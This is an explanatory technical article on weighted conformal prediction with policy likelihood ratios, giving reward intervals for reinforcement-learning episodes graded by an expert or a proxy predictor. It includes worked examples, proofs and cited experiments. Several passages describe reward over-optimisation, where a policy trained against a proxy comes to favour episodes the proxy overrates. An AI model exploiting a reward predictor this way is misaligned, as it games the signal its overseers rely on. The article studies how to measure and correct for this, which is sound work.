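# Weighted conformal prediction with policy likelihood ratios and the collapse of effective sample size

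## Predicting rewards from a few labelled episodes

Weighted conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error intervals around a model's predictions when the cases the model is used on differ, in a known way, from the cases on which its errors were measured. It might help in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by making actions that lead to high reward more probable. The system follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One complete run of the policy is an episode, or trajectory. For many tasks the desired reward is an expert's careful judgement, but experts are slow, so they label only a few episodes. A reward predictor trained on those labels scores the rest, and the people running the training want to know how far each predicted reward may be from the one the expert would have given.

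*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes this problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but must do well on all of them. The first approach it lists is to combine a reward predictor with some weighting or uncertainty estimate, since a predicted reward deserves less confidence than a known one. It does not specify the form of that estimate, which could be an interval around the predicted reward that contains the expert's reward with a stated probability, such as 90%.

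A recent experiment comes close to this arrangement. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) trains a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write 1000-word stories. Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model standing in for a human expert, grades some of the stories out of 100, and a proxy reward model, also built from Qwen3-8B, grades the others. Training on the expert's grades alone took on the order of 100,000 grades. A protocol that turns the expert's comments into a grading rubric for the proxy used about 3,000 and recovered up to 35% of the improvement, while the proxy without such help recovered 8%. Ye and Benton compare proxies by how closely their grades correlate with the expert's. This helps in choosing a proxy, but it doesn't give a margin of error for the proxy's grade on a particular story.

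*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to match the marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 that mathematicians gave to proofs. The verifier's reward was one minus the absolute difference between its mark and theirs. The verifier was then the reward model for a proof generator that kept changing. Here, the same absolute difference can serve as the score, which measures how badly a prediction fits a label.

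### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), the split version is more common in practice. It works as follows.

1. Train the reward predictor on some of the labelled episodes, then freeze it.
2. Take n other labelled episodes, the calibration episodes, and compute the absolute error of the predicted reward on each.
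3. Add one error of infinite size to the list.
4. Sort the n + 1 errors and pick the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the miss rate the user accepts. Call this error q.
5. For a new episode, report the predicted reward plus or minus q.

Suppose there are 19 calibration stories and α is 0.1. Then k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 12 points, a story that the proxy grades at 70 gets the interval from 58 to 82.

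The method doesn't require a good predictor, but a bad one makes large errors on the calibration episodes, which makes q large and the intervals wide. Noise in the labels also widens the intervals. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its grades had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If that noise is about normal, even a predictor that always matched the expert's average grade would need intervals of roughly 7 or 8 points on either side for 90% coverage.

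The calibration episodes have to stay out of training, because a predictor overfits its training labels and its errors on them are too small. Using the calibration episodes to choose between predictors causes a subtler version of the same problem. Ye and Benton try 20 candidate grading prompts and keep the three that agree best with the expert on 800 graded stories. Because those 800 grades were used to choose the proxy, calibrating intervals would require fresh ones. More generally, Angelopoulos and colleagues show in an exercise that picking the predictor with the lower calibration error loses the coverage guarantee.

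Coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true reward, is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α if the episodes are exchangeable. A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The labelled and unlabelled episodes are therefore exchangeable if one policy produces the pool and the operator sends a random few to the expert, but not if the operator picks the strange-looking ones. Choosing at random may lose little here. Ye and Benton also tried sending the expert the stories on which the proxy's grades varied most, and the resulting proxies agreed with the expert no better than those from random selection.

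The proof depends on how the new episode's unobserved error ranks among the n calibration errors. If these n + 1 errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k in step 4.

The infinite error replaces the new error, which is unseen. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows why this substitution is harmless. If the new error is larger than q, raising it to infinity does not change the k-th smallest value in the list, so the new error was already outside the k smallest. If it is no larger than q, it was among them. The interval therefore contains the true reward exactly when the new error is among the k smallest.

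If no errors are tied, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the intervals are not overly cautious. Ties can push coverage higher. With only three possible marks, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, many errors will be equal, and an interval of ±0.5 around a mark of 0.5 contains every possible mark.

A biased choice of episodes can break exchangeability, and so, less obviously, can drawing several episodes from the same prompt. The 800 stories came from 50 prompts, with 16 stories per prompt. Stories on one topic resemble each other more than they resemble a story on a new topic, so the 800 errors and the error on a new topic are not exchangeable. A careful user would keep one story per prompt and count 50 calibration episodes.

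How few episodes will do? The interval is finite only if the k-th smallest error is a real one and not the added infinity, which means k can be at most n. That requires (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A finite interval needs at least 9 calibration episodes at 90% coverage, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%. With 8 episodes at 90%, k is 8.1 rounded up to 9, and the ninth error is the infinite one, so the interval includes every possible reward. With exactly the minimum number of episodes, q is the largest calibration error, so one badly graded episode can set the width of every interval.

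### What the 90% is an average over

The rank argument treats the calibration episodes and the new episode as jointly random, so the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the expert might have labelled and all the episodes the policy might produce. But a user has only one calibration set and cares about particular episodes.

The coverage of intervals built from one particular calibration set is called training-conditional coverage, and it varies from set to set. Angelopoulos and colleagues give its exact distribution for independent episodes and scores without ties. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1), which has mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For 90% intervals, the variance is 0.09/(n + 2).

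| Calibration episodes | Error that sets the half-width | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th smallest | 9.0 points |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 6.5 points |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 3.0 points |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 0.9 points |

With 9 labelled episodes, about 13% of calibration sets give intervals whose real coverage is below 80%. With 19, about 8% still do. The minimum number of labels needed for a finite interval therefore gives little assurance about the coverage from any particular calibration set.

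The coverage guarantee is an average over episodes, so it can hold even when coverage is poor for some kinds of episode. Suppose 90% of a policy's episodes are ordinary and 10% are of a kind the predictor handles badly, and the intervals contain the true reward for 95% of the ordinary episodes and 45% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. Better score functions can reduce such differences, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that no method can ensure useful coverage at every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

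### When the policy changes

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed policy, but training changes the policy. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward predictor on labelled outputs of the initial policy, then uses it to supply rewards for the unlabelled 80% of outputs while the policy learns. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this gave 97.3% of the performance of training with every label. However, the labels were mostly checked answers, and Luo and colleagues leave expert-graded proofs to future work. Final performance also doesn't measure the error of a single predicted reward late in training.

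The policy that produced the labelled episodes is the behaviour policy, and the changed one is the target policy. If training raises the share of hard episodes in the invented example from 10% to 50%, coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70, even though the predictor, q and the expert's standards stay the same. The new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, and it tends to be large. Coverage would have risen if training had moved the policy towards ordinary episodes. But training against a predictor favours the episodes that the predictor overrates, where the errors are large.

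*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that as a policy trains, its responses gradually become unlike the reward model's training data, which can leave the reward model's scores miscalibrated. When Ye and Benton trained against the unaided proxy, the expert's grades rose and then fell within a few hundred steps. After 350 steps, even prompted proxies rebuilt with fresh expert feedback generally agreed less with the expert than the proxies had at the start.

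None of these works measured how drift affects the coverage of an interval, so the evidence comes from ordinary supervised learning. Tibshirani and colleagues took 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, fitted a linear regression, and built 90% split conformal intervals over 5,000 random splits of the data. Average coverage was 90.2% on test points from the same distribution, but fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test points to favour certain values of two of the five inputs. That shift was fixed in advance and did not depend on where the regression was wrong, so it probably reduces coverage less than the shift caused by a policy that trains against its own reward predictor.

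Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. Here the input is the episode and the label is the expert's reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) interprets over-optimisation as a result of covariate shift. If the reward model cannot represent the expert's judgement exactly, the version that best fits the old policy's outputs is generally not the one that best fits the new policy's, even with unlimited labels.

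The assumption holds if the expert would grade a given episode the same way whichever policy produced it. It fails if the expert grows stricter over the months, or if the operator replaces the grading model with a newer one. An episode that fools the expert does not violate the assumption, because the interval is still valid for the expert's grade even though that grade is wrong.

The standard covariate shift model also assumes that the new episode is independent of the calibration episodes, and policy training can easily break this assumption. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) treats policy optimisation as a case of feedback covariate shift, where the training and test data depend on each other. In a first round, the target policy does not depend on the calibration grades if they are kept out of training for both the predictor and the policy. A second round that reuses the grades loses this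 separation. Ye and Benton collect 100 expert grades every 50 steps to check for over-optimisation, use them to decide whether to continue training, and then add them to the store from which they rebuild the proxy. This is a sensible use of scarce labels, but it makes later policies depend on those grades.

What makes covariate shift tractable is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an episode under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy:

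w(episode) = p_target(episode) / p_behaviour(episode).

In the example, a hard episode has a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and an ordinary one has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration error in proportion to its ratio when computing the quantile, so that the old errors resemble a sample from the new policy. In most applications an analyst has to estimate the ratio from data, but an operator who has kept both versions of a language model can compute it from the probabilities the two versions assign to the same text.

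The ratio must be finite, which requires overlap: the behaviour policy must give positive probability to every episode the target policy can produce. Suppose the old policy chose only among the 50 most likely next words and the new one chooses among all of them. Then some of the new episodes had probability zero under the old policy, and no number of old episodes, however they are weighted, gives any information about the predictor's errors on them. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every text some positive probability, so overlap holds. But a kind of episode that the old policy produced once in a million runs will almost certainly be missing from a few hundred labelled ones. If the new policy produces it often, the few calibration episodes closest to the new behaviour can end up with most of the weight. This leaves a small effective sample size, which is the number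 of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative.

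## Building a reward interval when the ratios are known

When an operator can compute every episode's likelihood ratio exactly, the method of Tibshirani and colleagues changes only how split conformal prediction computes the quantile, not the predictor or its errors. The procedure for a new episode is as follows.

1. Take the n calibration episodes, with absolute errors e_1, …, e_n and ratios w_1, …, w_n.
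2. Compute the ratio w_new of the new episode. This requires the episode itself but not its reward.
3. Add an infinite error to the list and give it the weight w_new.
4. Divide every weight by the total, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
5. Starting from the smallest error, add up the shares until the sum reaches 1 − α. Call the error at that point q.
6. Report the predicted reward plus or minus q.

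In symbols, the shares are

p_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + w_new) for calibration episode i, and

p_new = w_new / (w_1 + … + w_n + w_new) for the infinite error.

The half-width q is the weighted (1 − α) quantile of the errors, which is the smallest number t for which the errors no larger than t have shares adding up to at least 1 − α. If all the ratios are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1) and q is the k-th smallest error, as in the unweighted method.

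### An example with nine episodes

Suppose nine calibration episodes have errors from 0.1 to 0.9 on a grading scale from 0 to 5, and the target coverage is 80%. The weights rise with the errors, as they would if training had moved the policy towards episodes where the predictor makes larger errors. The new episode has weight 1, which brings the total weight to 9.6.

| Error | Weight | Share | Running sum | Running sum with equal weights |
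|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.2% | 12.5% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.3% | 18.8% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.3% | 27.1% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 10.4% | 37.5% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 20.8% | 58.3% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 31.3% | 89.6% | 90% |
| infinite | 1 | 10.4% | 100% | 100% |

With equal weights, the running sum reaches 80% at the eighth error, so the half-width is 0.8. With the ratios, the sum is 58.3% at that point, and the half-width is 0.9. The interval for a predicted reward of 3 is then 2.1 to 3.9 instead of 2.2 to 3.8.

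Weighting can also make intervals narrower. If the same weights were reversed, with 3 on the smallest error and 0.2 on the largest, the sum would pass 80% at the sixth error and the half-width would be 0.6. The policy would be producing more of the episodes that the predictor handles well, so the unweighted interval would be wider than necessary.

The unweighted method gives every new episode the same half-width, but here the half-width depends on w_new, because a larger w_new gives the infinite error a larger share of the total weight. The nine calibration weights add up to 8.6, so q stays at 0.9 for any w_new up to 2.15. Above that, the nine real errors have less than 80% of the total weight, and the interval is infinite. This takes little computing because the operator sorts the errors only once, and each new episode changes only the total.

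Leaving out the infinite error lowers coverage noticeably when there are few labels. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the example of ten equally weighted episodes and a 90% target. Without the infinite error, q is the ninth smallest error and coverage is 9/11, or about 82%. With it, q is the largest of the ten errors and coverage is 10/11, or about 91%. With 1,000 equally weighted episodes, coverage would still be 89.9% without the infinite error.

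### Constant factors cancel

If the operator multiplies every ratio by the same constant, including the new episode's, the shares don't change, so the operator only needs to know the ratios up to a common factor. Suppose, for example, that the target policy discards all outputs that fail a format check. The probability of an output that passes is the model's probability for it divided by the overall pass rate. The operator may not know the pass rate, but it is the same for every passing output, so it cancels. Calibration episodes that would fail the check get weight zero.

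The cancellation also helps when the ratio of a long text is too large or too small for a computer to store. The operator can work with logarithms, subtract the largest log ratio from all of them, and then exponentiate.

In a third use, from medical statistics, *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) uses data from patients who received a treatment to predict how a patient would have responded to it. If a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment with probability e(x), the ratio is proportional to 1/e(x), and the overall share of treated patients cancels. The same idea would let an operator send strange-looking episodes to the expert more often than ordinary ones, even though this uneven sampling breaks the unweighted guarantee. The operator gives every episode a nonzero probability e of going to the expert and divides the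 episode's policy ratio by e.

Normalising the weights wastes some information, because it doesn't use the fact that an exact ratio averages 1 under the behaviour policy. Pournaderi shows that in large samples the usual threshold is as precise as possible only if, under the target policy, the ratio is uncorrelated with whether the interval contains the reward. After drift towards hard episodes the two are probably correlated, because the episodes with large ratios tend to be the ones the interval misses. Pournaderi gives a correction that recovers the lost precision, but the corrected threshold no longer has a coverage guarantee for small samples.

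### Why the guarantee holds

In the invented example, the share of hard episodes rises from 10% to 50%, which gives hard episodes a ratio of 5 and ordinary ones a ratio of about 0.56. Among 100 typical calibration episodes, the 10 hard ones have a total weight of 50, and so do the 90 ordinary ones. Hard episodes therefore make up half of the weighted calibration set, as they do under the new policy.

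This explains why weighting works with many episodes, but the guarantee also holds with few. The proof relies on a property that Tibshirani and colleagues call weighted exchangeability. Let z stand for an episode together with its reward. The quantities z_1, …, z_{n+1} are weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

f(z_1, …, z_{n+1}) = u_1(z_1) × … × u_{n+1}(z_{n+1}) × g(z_1, …, z_{n+1}),

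where each position has its own weight function u and g has the same value for every ordering of its inputs. Ordinary exchangeability is the case in which every u equals 1.

Labelled episodes from an old policy and one episode from a new policy fit this definition. Write b(z) for the density of an episode and its reward under the behaviour policy. If the expert grades in the same way throughout, the density under the target policy is w(z) × b(z), where w depends only on the episode. The n calibration episodes and the new one are independent, so their joint density is

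b(z_1) × … × b(z_n) × b(z_{n+1}) × w(z_{n+1}).

The product of the b terms doesn't depend on the order. The weight function is the likelihood ratio at the last position and 1 at every other position.

Now imagine that someone shuffles the n + 1 episodes, with their rewards, and hides which one came from the new policy. How probable is it that episode i was the new one? There are n! orderings that put episode i last. Each has a density of w_i times the same product of b terms. The orderings that put some other episode j last have the same form with w_j in place of w_i. After dividing by the total, both n! and the product cancel, and the probability is

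w_i / (w_1 + … + w_{n+1}),

which is the share from step 4.

We can check this with one calibration episode and one new episode. Suppose that, after shuffling, we see that one is hard and the other is ordinary. The old policy produces an ordinary episode and the new policy a hard one with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The reverse has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The hard episode is therefore the new one with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, and the formula gives the same answer, 5/(5 + 0.56) = 0.9.

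Given the shuffled set, the new error equals the error of episode i with probability p_i. By the definition of a quantile, the errors no larger than the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 errors have a total probability of at least 1 − α, so the new error is among them with at least that probability. This holds for every possible set of episodes, so it also holds on average over sets. The procedure can replace the unseen new error with infinity for the same reason as in the unweighted method.

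*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) describes the same procedure as a test of each candidate reward. The test assumes that the candidate is the new episode's true reward and calculates the new episode's error. The candidate's p-value is the total share of the episodes, including the new one, whose errors are at least that large. The interval keeps every candidate with a p-value above α. In the nine-episode example, where α = 0.2, a reward 0.85 away from the prediction has a p-value of (3 + 1)/9.6 = 0.42 and is kept. A reward 0.95 away has a p-value of 1/9.6 = 0.10 and is excluded.

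*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument beyond independent data and a single ratio to any joint density, provided one can compute the probability of each ordering of the data. Ten episodes already have 3,628,800 orderings. Weighting by a likelihood ratio is practical because all orderings with the same last episode are equally probable, which leaves n + 1 numbers to compute.

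### Why coverage can be far above the target

For unweighted intervals without tied errors, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), because the running sum of equal shares rises in steps of 1/(n + 1) and can't overshoot 1 − α by more than one step. Weighted intervals have no such general limit. Each step is as large as the corresponding episode's share, so an episode with a large share can push the sum well past 1 − α.

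The last calibration episode in the example has 31% of the weight, and adding it raises the running sum from 58% to 90%, so no threshold gives exactly 80%. If the new episode's error is larger than 0.9, coverage given this set of ten episodes is 89.6%. If it is smaller, the other nine episodes together have only 69% of the weight, so the threshold has to include the error of 0.9, and coverage given the set is 100%. Either way, an operator who wanted 80% coverage gets more than that and a wider interval.

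Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, find the same quantity when calibration and test data come from one distribution and the weights focus calibration on particular kinds of case. For weighting schemes that preserve average coverage, the excess coverage is at most the expected value of the largest share of weight on any single score. Ties make this worse because tied errors enter the sum together.

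An upper limit therefore needs some condition on the weights. Lei and Candès provide one for scores without ties. If the average of w^r under the behaviour policy is finite for some power r, coverage is at most

1 − α + c × n^(1/r − 1),

where the constant c depends on r and on a bound for that average. If the ratio never exceeds some fixed limit, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does without weights. If only the average squared ratio is finite, r is 2 and the excess shrinks like 1/√n, so a hundred times as many labels reduce it by a factor of ten. With r = 1, a condition that every likelihood ratio meets because its average is 1, the formula allows the same excess however many labels there are.

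### Tests of the method

Exact ratios restored average coverage to 90.8% in the aircraft-wing experiment, but a robotics experiment is closer to a change of policy with a fixed predictor. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) used a released model that predicts a robot arm's next camera observation from its recent observations and actions. They imitated two policies by sampling from 192 recorded transitions with different probabilities, one favouring small arm movements and the other large ones. The model made larger errors on large movements. For each of three strengths of shift, they calibrated on 500 draws from the first policy, tested on 10,000 draws from the second, and repeated this 50 times.

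At a 90% target, unweighted coverage fell to 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0% as the shift grew. Weighting by the exact ratios restored coverage to 90.5%, 91.8% and 91.0%. When the ratios were estimated almost perfectly, the intervals' average half-width was only 8% larger under the strongest shift than with no shift.

The experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, as they did here because both policies sampled from the same pool of recorded outcomes. The experiment covered only single actions, not whole episodes, and their ratios ranged from about 0.05 to 20 under the strongest shift. The intervals were for the next observation rather than a reward.

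*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) builds reward intervals for a language model while it trains. It uses the absolute error of the predicted reward as the score and places the new response's weight at infinity, as in step 3. The main experiments also rescale the errors to allow for rewards that are harder to predict. At each training step, the method estimates new ratios and uses the resulting intervals to decide which responses to reinforce. The trained models beat the strongest competing semi-supervised method by 5.2% in relative accuracy on familiar kinds of benchmark and by 7.0% on unfamiliar ones. These figures measure how useful the intervals are as a training signal and are weak evidence about coverage. Because the ratios are estimates, the guarantee for exact ratios doesn't apply.

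Lee and colleagues' rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so they cut off any part of an interval outside that range. This does not reduce coverage, and any operator with a bounded grading scale can do the same.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on exact ratios, overlap between the policies, an unchanged labelling standard, and a predictor and target policy chosen without using the calibration labels.

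Outside language models, the hardest requirement is often knowing the ratios exactly, up to a common factor. *Conformal Policy Control* names the difficulty of evaluating such ratios in high-dimensional spaces as a main reason people seldom use these methods in practice. An operator with both sets of model weights avoids most of that difficulty, but must use the probabilities with which each policy actually sampled, including its temperature setting and any restriction to the most likely words. Lei and Candès show that wrong ratios lower coverage by at most half the average absolute difference between the ratio used and the true one, where the average is over the behaviour policy and both ratios have mean 1. Ignoring the shift amounts to using a ratio of 1 everywhere. For the policy whose hard episodes rise from 10% to 50%, the bound then allows a worst-case loss of 40 points, while the actual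 loss was 20.

Tibshirani and colleagues assume overlap, which makes a finite interval possible, but Lei and Candès point out that the lower limit on coverage holds without it. If the old policy could never have produced a new episode, that episode's ratio is infinite, so all the weight goes to the infinite error and the interval includes every reward. Such an interval is certain to cover the true reward but is useless.

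The ratio depends on the episode alone only if the labelling standard stays the same. If the expert's standards change, the true ratio has a second factor, which is the new probability of a grade for that episode divided by the old one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee that includes such a factor, but to use it an operator would have to know how the grading had changed. The requirement is stricter when the weights come from a summary of the episode. Lee and colleagues compute ratios on a short list of judgements about each response, so they need the distribution of the reward given those judgements to be the same whichever policy wrote the response, and they assume that this is approximately true.

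Finally, as in the unweighted method, the predictor must not depend on the calibration labels. The operator may switch to a better predictor trained on other labels, but must then recompute every calibration error. The target policy must not depend on the calibration labels either. If it did, exchanging the new episode with a calibration episode would also change the policy, and w would no longer give the relative probability of the two orderings. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (Fannjiang et al., 2022) formalises this problem as feedback covariate shift.

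A policy trained without the calibration labels can change many times and still meet this requirement. Each saved version is a new target policy with its own ratios, and the operator can reuse the same calibration errors for all of them. The guarantee holds for each version separately, but not necessarily for all versions at once, because an unlucky set of calibration episodes affects the intervals for every version.

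## Choosing which ratio to weight by

The likelihood ratio to weight by depends on whether the operator wants a reward interval before or after the new policy produces an episode. Afterward, only the expert's reward is missing. Beforehand, the operator knows only the starting state, such as the prompt for a story, so the interval must also account for everything the policy might do from there.

Most published experiments are in off-policy evaluation, which uses data from an old policy to predict how a new one would perform, so they deal mainly with intervals for episodes that have not happened yet. Their rewards come from a simulator or users' behaviour, not an expert's grades, and none involves a policy that trains against a learned reward predictor.

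### Weighting a finished episode

Consider an episode that visits states s_1, …, s_T and takes actions a_1, …, a_T. Under a policy π, its probability is

p(s_1) × π(a_1 | s_1) × d(s_2 | s_1, a_1) × π(a_2 | s_2) × … × d(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) × π(a_T | s_T),

where p is the probability of the starting state and d, the environment's dynamics, is the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Changing the policy changes only the π factors. When we divide the target policy's probability by the behaviour policy's, p and every d cancel, which leaves

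w(episode) = [π_target(a_1 | s_1) / π_behaviour(a_1 | s_1)] × … × [π_target(a_T | s_T) / π_behaviour(a_T | s_T)].

This product is the trajectory ratio. When a language model writes a story, each action is a token (a short piece of text) and the state is the text so far, so the dynamics are trivial. When an agent browses the web, the dynamics include whatever the websites send back. Nobody could write down the probabilities of those responses, but the operator doesn't need them.

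The cancellation fails if something besides the policy has changed. If the new policy gets a different mix of prompts, the ratio must also be multiplied by the new probability of the prompt divided by the old one. If a website now responds differently, the ratio needs a factor for the dynamics, which the operator can rarely compute.

If the grading standard stays the same, a change of policy is covariate shift with the whole episode as the input, so the trajectory ratio can be used directly in the procedure for known ratios. But this ratio is a product of many factors and varies more as episodes get longer, which is a reason to look for a ratio over something smaller than the episode.

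### Knowing only the starting state

Suppose a prompt led to a hard episode 10% of the time under the old policy and leads to one 50% of the time under the new policy. The expert grades each episode as before, but the distribution of grades for this prompt has changed, so this is no longer covariate shift when the prompt is the input. A ratio over prompts alone would equal 1 everywhere, because the prompts are the same, so weighting by it would correct nothing.

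*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) solves this by weighting on the starting state and the reward together. The weighted exchangeability argument still works because it requires only the ratio of the two joint densities. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extends the idea to episodes with many steps and relates the new ratio to the trajectory ratio.

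The derivation is short. Let y be the reward and P(y | episode) the probability that an episode earns it. To find the probability of starting at s_1 and earning y under the target policy, we sum over all episodes that start at s_1:

P_target(s_1, y) = Σ P(y | episode) × P_target(episode) = Σ P(y | episode) × w(episode) × P_behaviour(episode).

Now divide by P_behaviour(s_1, y). The factor that multiplies each w(episode) becomes the probability of that episode under the behaviour policy, given that it started at s_1 and earned y. Therefore

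w(s_1, y) = E_behaviour[w(episode) | s_1, y].

The ratio for a starting state and reward is the average trajectory ratio of the old episodes that share them.

This averaging makes the weights more even. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

w(s_1, y)² ≤ E_behaviour[w(episode)² | s_1, y].

Averaging both sides over the behaviour policy gives

E_behaviour[w(s_1, y)²] ≤ E_behaviour[w(episode)²].

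The second moment is therefore never larger than that of the trajectory ratio. The gap is the average variance of the trajectory ratio among episodes with the same start and reward.

An invented example shows where the saving comes from. An agent answering a question first decides whether to check its sources, then whether to write a long or a short answer. The old policy checks sources and writes a long answer with probability 0.5 each, and the new policy does so with probability 0.8 each. The expert cares only about whether the agent checks its sources.

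| Sources | Answer | Old probability | New probability | Trajectory ratio | Grade | Ratio given the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| checked | long | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 4 | 1.6 |
| checked | short | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 4 | 1.6 |
| unchecked | long | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.4 |
| unchecked | short | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.4 |

The trajectory ratio has a second moment of 1.85, and the ratio given the grade has one of 1.36. The choice of length is independent of the grade, so its factor averages to 1 given the grade. In a long text, many of the policy's changes probably add noise to the trajectory ratio in this way without changing the reward.

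The smoother ratio has two drawbacks, even for an operator who has both policies. The first is that it takes more computation. The infinite error's weight is now w(s_1, y), which depends on the unknown reward, so the operator has to try every candidate reward, recompute the threshold, and keep the candidate if its score is no larger than the threshold. Marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 require three calculations, and a continuous reward requires a grid. Because the threshold changes with the candidate, the kept rewards can have gaps between them. Reporting the whole range from the lowest to the highest kept reward never reduces coverage.

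The other drawback of the averaged ratio is that it must be estimated. An operator can compute the trajectory ratio of any given episode, but not its average over all the episodes that might have earned the same reward. Estimating that average requires data that include rewards, which are scarce here. Taufiq and colleagues prove that Lei and Candès's bound on the coverage lost to wrong ratios also applies to errors in this estimate.

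### Weighting by features of an episode

An intermediate option between the whole episode and the starting state is to weight by a summary, such as the topic, the length or a list of judgements about the text. By the same derivation, the ratio for any set of features is the average trajectory ratio among old episodes that share those features, and Jensen's inequality applies again. This average doesn't involve rewards, so the operator can estimate it from unlabelled episodes, which cost far less than expert grades.

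Weighting by features alone is valid if the predictor's error has the same distribution under both policies among episodes with the same features.

Weighting by the ratio over features is valid if the expert and the predictor see only the features. For example, suppose a language model reasons at length before it answers, and both the expert and the predictor read only the answer. The ratio over answers is then valid, and it is smoother than the ratio over the full text. But the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, so the operator would have to estimate that probability.

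The features also suffice if the trajectory ratio is the same for all episodes that share them, because the two policies then produce those episodes in the same proportions. For example, if training changed only an agent's first action, the starting state and first action would suffice, whatever the expert looked at.

Feature ratios fail when the policy changes in a way the features don't capture. In the earlier example, hard episodes rise from 10% to 50%. If the only feature is the topic, and every topic is as common as before, every feature ratio is 1. The weighted interval is then the same as the unweighted one, and coverage is 70% instead of 90%. Checking the weights would not reveal the problem, since they would all be equal.

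Training against a reward predictor can easily produce this failure. Among episodes that look alike on the chosen features, training rewards the policy for producing the ones the predictor overrates. Lee and colleagues assume that their list of judgements captures enough about a response. This is therefore a strong assumption, and it becomes less safe the longer the policy trains. Adding the reward to the features removes the need for it, provided the score depends only on those features and the reward, but the operator then needs labelled episodes to estimate the ratio.

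### Tests with a single decision

A contextual bandit is a problem with one-step episodes. The policy sees a context, takes one action and receives an outcome. Taufiq and colleagues build an interval for the outcome given the context but not the action.

1. Split the old data into training and calibration sets.
2. On the training set, fit a model of the behaviour policy and a model of the probability density of each outcome given the context and action.
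3. For a context x and outcome y, draw actions from each policy and average the modelled density of y over them. The target policy's average divided by the behaviour policy's is the estimate of w(x, y).
4. Compute the calibration scores and weight them by these ratios.
5. For a new context, go through a grid of outcomes and keep those whose score is within the weighted threshold.

Their score measures how far the outcome falls outside the range between a low and a high learned quantile of the outcome, and is negative when the outcome falls inside it. Unlike an absolute error, this score allows wider intervals for contexts where outcomes vary more.

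The main simulation had four possible actions, normally distributed outcomes and 5,000 calibration points. Taufiq and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs, with 500 simulated actions per policy and a grid of 100 outcomes. These results are for the largest of their three policy shifts, with a 90% target.

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted conformal | 0.85 | 9.00 |
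| Weighted, exact ratios | 0.90 | 9.59 |
| Weighted, estimated ratios | 0.91 | 9.97 |
| Quantiles simulated from the outcome model | 0.87 | 8.33 |
| Reweighted quantiles of all old outcomes | 0.94 | 43.12 |
| Union of one interval per action | 0.96 | 11.40 |

With estimated ratios, coverage stayed between 0.90 and 0.91 across the three settings, while the average interval length grew from 9.08, with no shift, to 9.97. With exact ratios, intervals only about 7% longer than the unweighted ones restored the missing coverage. The reweighted quantiles gave very long intervals because they don't use the context. The union was too conservative because it doesn't account for how often the new policy takes each action.

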